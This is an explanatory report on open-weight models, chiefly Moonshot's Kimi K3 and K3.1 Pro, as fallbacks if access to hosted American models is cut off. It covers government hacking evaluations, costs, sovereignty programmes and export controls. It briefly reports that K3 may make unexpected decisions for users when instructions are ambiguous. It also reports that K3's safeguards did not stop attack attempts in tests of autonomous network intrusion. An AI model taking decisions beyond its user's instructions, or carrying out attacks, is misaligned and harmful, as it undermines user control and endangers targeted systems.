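Open-weight models are the obvious fallback for users who lose access to a hosted model, because a user who has already downloaded a model can't lose it to a government order or a closed account. How useful the fallback is depends on how far the open model trails the hosted one and whether the user has somewhere to run it.

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, about two weeks after Fable 5 came back. The company later published the weights under its own licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. K3 soon topped a major coding leaderboard ahead of Fable 5, and two governments tested its hacking ability within a week.

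### The joint British and American test

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published their preliminary assessment on 23 July. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) used two main tests. In ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, the model must turn a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack. The test covers 41 flaws and tracks how far the model gets with each, up to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target.

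The second test, The Last Ones, simulates a company network with about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete a 32-step attack, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76.2% on average |
| Flaws that led to arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | Not reported | 20 on average |
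| Average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Network attacks completed, out of 10 | 1 | Not reported | 6 and 7 for the two best |

The 76.2% figure comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, and the other figures come from the institutes' own page.

K3 completed one attack in ten attempts, which shows that an open-weight model can break through a small, weakly defended network by itself. Ten attempts are too few to estimate reliably how often it would succeed, since a model with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 44% could plausibly succeed once in ten. The simulated network also had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty for the model.

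The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so they compared K3 with versions that most foreign customers can't use. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The engineer at the Portuguese water company may therefore lose less by switching to K3 than the table suggests. K3 could even help with requests that Fable 5 would pass to an older model, though attackers get the same benefit.

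A second outside test, Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, supports the same conclusion. It found K3 much more reliable than GLM-5.2 in long attacks, but K3 had no verified successes on Irregular's hardest set of problems.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The gap between open-weight and closed models is usually measured by how long ago a closed model had the same ability. In May 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. In July, it judged GLM-5.2 comparable overall to an American model from about six months earlier, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. AISI tested the same two Chinese models on hacking alone and put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder.

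These figures predate Kimi K3.1 Pro, a stronger model that Moonshot released in October. Moonshot put its weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave K3.1 Pro 55 points on its general index, 11 more than K3 and three fewer than the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro*, from the Belarusian site kv.by, calculated that releasing the weights would shrink the gap between the best open and closed models from 12 points to 3.

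K3.1 Pro does less well on Agent Arena, which ranks models by what happens in real users' sessions, including complaints, corrections and failed commands. It came first among open-weight models but only 13th overall, according to the Chinese site IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

Moonshot's own results also vary a lot by task. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of command-line work, just behind Opus 5.5's 66.4%. It scored 38.1% on a scientific version of that test, against 68.1% for GPT-6 Astra, and 31.5% on rebuilding programs from their compiled form, against 65% for Opus 5.5. A company that mainly needs routine programming could switch to K3.1 Pro with little loss, but a research laboratory might lose much more.

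Hacking ability is harder to judge because Moonshot deliberately reduced it in the open-weight version by removing cybersecurity data from two stages of training. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company announced the reduction as fears grew about AI-powered attacks. In an internal Moonshot test that used recently discovered flaws, the change lowered the model's score from 90.5% to 81%, still far above the 33.3% scored by its predecessor, K3.

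If Moonshot keeps the fuller model for itself or for chosen customers, people who download K3.1 Pro get a weakened version, as Fable 5 users do. They can train it further on cybersecurity data, but would have to find the data and pay for the training.

### What it takes to run Kimi

K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights but uses only about 104 billion of them, or 3.7%, for each token. This design, called a mixture of experts, reduces computation but doesn't save much memory, because the next token may use different weights and all of them have to be ready.

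At two bytes each, the weights take up about 5.6 terabytes. Rounding them to half a byte each reduces this to 1.4 terabytes. Holding the larger version would take 70 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and holding the smaller one would take 18, not counting the memory needed for users' conversations.

For K3, Moonshot recommends linking at least 64 AI chips, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour, the price DeepSeek assumed in its 2024 accounts. This illustrative calculation leaves out engineers, and newer chips would cost more:

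- 64 chips × 8,760 hours = 560,640 chip-hours a year
- 560,640 × $2 ≈ $1.12 million a year

Moonshot's own service charges $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro, so the same money would buy about 112 billion tokens, or roughly 3,600 a second around the clock for a year. Few organisations would use that many, so for most, hosting the model themselves would cost more than using Moonshot's service, in exchange for more control.

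Many users of open-weight models don't host the models themselves. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a survey of start-up founders backed by the investment firm Y Combinator, in which nearly half of the responding companies ran most of their production work on open-weight models. These companies mostly used American hosts or their own hardware. A customer who uses Kimi through an American host no longer depends on Anthropic, but the US government still has authority over the host.

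A smaller complication is that Moonshot's licence requires a separate agreement with companies that sell K3.1 Pro as a service and earn more than $20 million a year, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. This would not affect the water company, but it could affect a European cloud provider that wanted to host the model for hundreds of such companies.

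### The options for a dependent country

Woodward and Rogoyski's August 2026 draft recommends that organisations use at least two independent suppliers, preferably in different producing countries, and have an open-weight model as well.

In practice, a buyer that wants a fallback if the US government orders access cut off would pair an American supplier with a Chinese one. A second American supplier would help in a commercial dispute or technical failure, but not against a US order. A model hosted by a Chinese company would protect against such an order, but the company could see the prompts. A water company might accept that for translating manuals but not for work on control software. France's Mistral is a third option, though its models are weaker than the best American and Chinese ones.

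The cheapest protection is for an organisation to download a model's weights while it can and keep a copy on its own disks. Woodward and Rogoyski advise against relying on a copy hosted by someone else, because a government can close a download site or hosting service as easily as an API. But the organisation can't use its copy in a cut-off unless it also has chips and people who know how to run the model. They therefore recommend that organisations regularly practise moving critical work to the fallback. This matters most for agents, since a program tuned to Claude's behaviour may fail with Kimi.

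Domestic hosting puts the chips in the user's own country. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that enough capacity for sensitive government work and critical infrastructure would cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting an open-weight model to a national language would cost less than $10 million, and a team to test models and train staff would cost tens of millions a year. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, but they are far below the $1 billion to $3 billion that Woodward and Rogoyski cite for training a single frontier model in late 2027.

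Countries that can't afford this can pool their capacity, as EU members do with supercomputers. Three governments sharing the 64 chips above would pay about $374,000 a year each. But an American order would probably cut off all three on the same day, and each would then want the whole machine, so they would need to agree beforehand on whose hospitals get priority.

Negotiated guarantees are the only option here that could preserve a country's access to the frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski want published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies if the producing country breaks its commitments. One possible route to such guarantees is the American AI Exports Program, through which US companies compete for federal support to sell chips, cloud services and models abroad as a package. CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026)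 argues that the programme's success may depend on whether it meets buyers' demands for more control.

A guarantee would still be hard to enforce against a government that cited an emergency. Buyers have more leverage if they control something the United States needs, such as the chipmaking machines made by the Dutch company ASML. Most countries have nothing comparable, so negotiating as a group is more attractive to them.

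Woodward and Rogoyski also think a poorer country would almost certainly be better protected today by fixing ordinary security weaknesses than by training its own model. Sorting through logs and reviewing code don't require a frontier model. The US government adopted part of their advice in a presidential memorandum of June 2026, which directed its own national security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their systems.

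### What national programmes have bought

The AI projects governments have announced go far beyond fallbacks. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 government-backed AI projects across 67 countries by mid-2026. The table combines CNAS figures with those from Woodward and Rogoyski.

| Programme | Approach | Scale | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Subsidised data centres | €200 billion target, with four or five sites of about 100,000 chips each | Imported chips |
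| United Arab Emirates | Close partnership with the United States | About $148 billion deployed at home and abroad since early 2024 | American chips and export conditions |
| India | Models for Indian languages and public services | 11 projects, the most of any country | Foreign chips and capital |
| Japan | Selected domestic models and computing | With the UAE, nearly two-thirds of all disclosed investment | Global supply chains |

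The investment figures are best read with caution because disclosed totals mix early plans with money governments have already spent. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* also found that many national projects lack clear funding and technical expertise.

The Emirati programme comes closest to the frontier, but it depends on American companies. Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion Sovereign AI Cloud has more than 4,000 Nvidia chips and is operated by Oracle. It has the benefit of keeping government data in the emirate, but it offers much less protection against a US order, because Oracle, as an American company, would have to obey one. Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) makes the same point about American exports generally. Partners can decide how to configure and govern a system, but the chips, frontier models and cloud underneath it remain American or under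 American control.

The EU is paying for data centres to make itself less dependent on foreign hosting, but the planned sites are small by frontier standards. Elon Musk's Colossus 2 data centre has about 550,000 chips, more than five times as many as one of the European sites would have. Industrial electricity also costs roughly twice as much in Europe as in America. India and Japan have narrower aims, which are easier to achieve. A model that handles Indian languages well is useful even if it doesn't match Claude, and Japan wants a fallback while remaining in global supply chains.

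CNAS found that more than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects disclose a foreign partner, and that four-fifths of those, or about half of all the projects, involve an American company. Woodward and Rogoyski give an older figure of about 70% with a foreign partner. The share with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between April and August, but those projects may still use foreign technology, since a government can build its own data centre and fill it with Nvidia chips.

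Some countries now train models from scratch because they fear losing access to foreign ones. South Korea's SK Telecom trained A.X K1, an open-weight model with 519 billion weights, on 1,024 to 1,536 Nvidia chips over about 73 days. That is 1.8 million to 2.7 million chip-hours, which would cost $3.6 million to $5.4 million at the same illustrative rate of $2 an hour, excluding staff and failed experiments.

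All of these home-grown models are far behind the frontier, and about two-thirds of them have fewer than 70 billion weights. They can still be good enough for a particular job. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a model trained in Switzerland, to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model translated them better than one of Meta's models. For general work, though, a government that wants a fallback next month would get much more from downloading Kimi.

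### US restrictions on Chinese models and on chips

In July 2026, days after K3 came out, the US government was reportedly considering restricting access to Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI and Anthropic pressed officials about their concerns with those models. The Little Tech Association, writing on behalf of 179 founders and member companies, asked the government to base safeguards on a model's abilities and uses, not on whether its weights are public. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.

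All of these companies have money at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with free models, while Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs them. Microsoft and Nvidia's security argument is still fairly strong, because a ban would restrict law-abiding American companies and do little to stop a foreign hacker who already had the weights.

A US restriction on the Chinese model Kimi could make American hosts drop it, remove it from American download sites, or discourage foreign companies that do business in the United States from using it, but it couldn't erase a copy stored in Lisbon. Woodward and Rogoyski see this as a further reason to keep a copy of the weights. Without one, a country may depend on decisions in Washington for both its American model and its Chinese substitute.

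The United States also influences fallbacks through chip export rules. In March 2026 the Commerce Department was discussing rules that would quickly approve orders of up to 1,000 Nvidia GB300 chips but require buyers of 200,000 or more to invest in American AI infrastructure. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* reports that the UAE had already agreed to invest a dollar in the United States for every dollar it spent on its own data centres. A fallback with 64 chips would fall well within that proposal's lightest tier. The November rule has since made even small orders harder for most buyers in Brazil, Thailand and three other countries.

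### Whether Beijing will keep allowing releases

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to their list of export controls. Under the draft, a company would need a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture of a model that was trained with at least 10^26 operations, has at least 2 trillion weights, or ranks in the global top ten for certain abilities, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

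Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion weights each, are above the size limit. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found only four Chinese models above the size limit in October and none that had reached the limit on training. A developer could avoid the size test by building a slightly smaller model, but a very good model might still meet the top-ten test.

The draft exempts technology that is already public, so it would not affect copies of Kimi that people have downloaded. It is less clear whether the exemption would cover a new model, which isn't public until its developer publishes it. The Chinese government says automatic approval may be available for open-source technology, which suggests that it doesn't plan to stop releases altogether. But automatic approval would still give officials a chance to block a release.

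The draft also differs from the US order of June on hosting. Foreigners could keep using a restricted Chinese model through an API or an app without an export licence, but a Chinese company would need one to install the model on servers abroad. Beijing would therefore control the form of access that gives foreign users the most independence, since a provider can switch off an API or an app.

Exporters have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October, and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights about three weeks later. That is encouraging, though developers also have a reason to publish before any rule becomes final. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the licensing rules as a proposal. Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect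 open-weight ecosystem* (2026) points out that Indian businesses that build on DeepSeek's or Alibaba's models face uncertainty about future releases and commercial use.

Even if releases stopped, K3.1 Pro would keep working, but it would gradually fall behind. The four-to-seven-month lag in hacking that AISI measured would grow by a month every month unless someone else published a better model.

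### Whether users can trust the weights

Running a Chinese model locally keeps prompts away from the Chinese developer, as long as the organisation stops the surrounding software from sending data out. It doesn't remove flaws that training put into the weights, such as the weakness CrowdStrike found in DeepSeek-R1 when prompts mentioned Tibet. Nobody has shown that Kimi has a similar flaw, but a user can't rule one out by inspecting the model's 2.8 trillion parameters.

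K3 also has an ordinary reliability problem. Moonshot warns that the model may make unexpected decisions for the user when instructions are ambiguous, and advises setting explicit limits. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend giving an agent only the passwords it needs, keeping it on a separate part of the network and watching what it does. These precautions apply equally to American models. With them in place, the Portuguese company could reasonably let Kimi inspect a copy of its control software, but it should be much more cautious about letting any model change the software that runs the pumps.

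### When a fallback pays for itself

Some people expect cut-offs to stay rare, because American developers want foreign customers and both producing countries depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories for advanced chips. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that "instruments, once demonstrated, tend to be reused". One order is too little evidence to estimate how often cut-offs will recur. A customer can instead work out how likely a cut-off would have to be for a fallback to be worth buying.

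Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a firm would lose $200,000 a day in an outage as long as the 18-day restriction of June 2026. A fallback costs $360,000 a year and prevents the whole loss:

- Loss from one outage: 18 × $200,000 = $3.6 million
- Break-even chance: $360,000 ÷ $3.6 million = 10% a year

The fallback saves money on average if the yearly chance of such an outage is above 10%. If it can do only half of the hosted models' work, it saves $1.8 million per outage and the break-even chance doubles to 20%, so the gap between Kimi and the hosted models affects the budget as well as performance. A firm that uses AI for routine coding may be close to the 10% figure, and one that does advanced scientific work closer to 20%.

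The length of the outage matters just as much. ENISA waited about 90 days to regain access to a Mythos model. At the same daily loss, an outage that long would cost $18 million, and a fallback that did half the work would pay for itself if the chance of such an outage were above 4% a year.

However, few firms would have lost $200,000 a day in June, because Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models kept working. The calculation better fits an order covering every American model a firm could switch to. Such an order is probably less likely than another order against a single developer, which a firm could guard against much more cheaply with a second American supplier.

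The break-even chance of an outage also depends on the type of fallback. Even if Kimi completely replaced the hosted model, renting 64 chips all year for $1.12 million would break even only if the yearly chance of an 18-day outage were 31%. The firm could instead spend $50,000 a year on storing the weights and practising the switch, and rent the chips only during an outage, for about $55,000. The break-even chance would then fall to about 3%, even if Kimi did only half of the hosted model's work.

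That cheaper plan depends on finding 64 available chips on the day of the cut-off, when thousands of other customers may be looking for them too. A firm can pay a local data centre to reserve some, which costs more but is still likely to be cheaper than running them all year.
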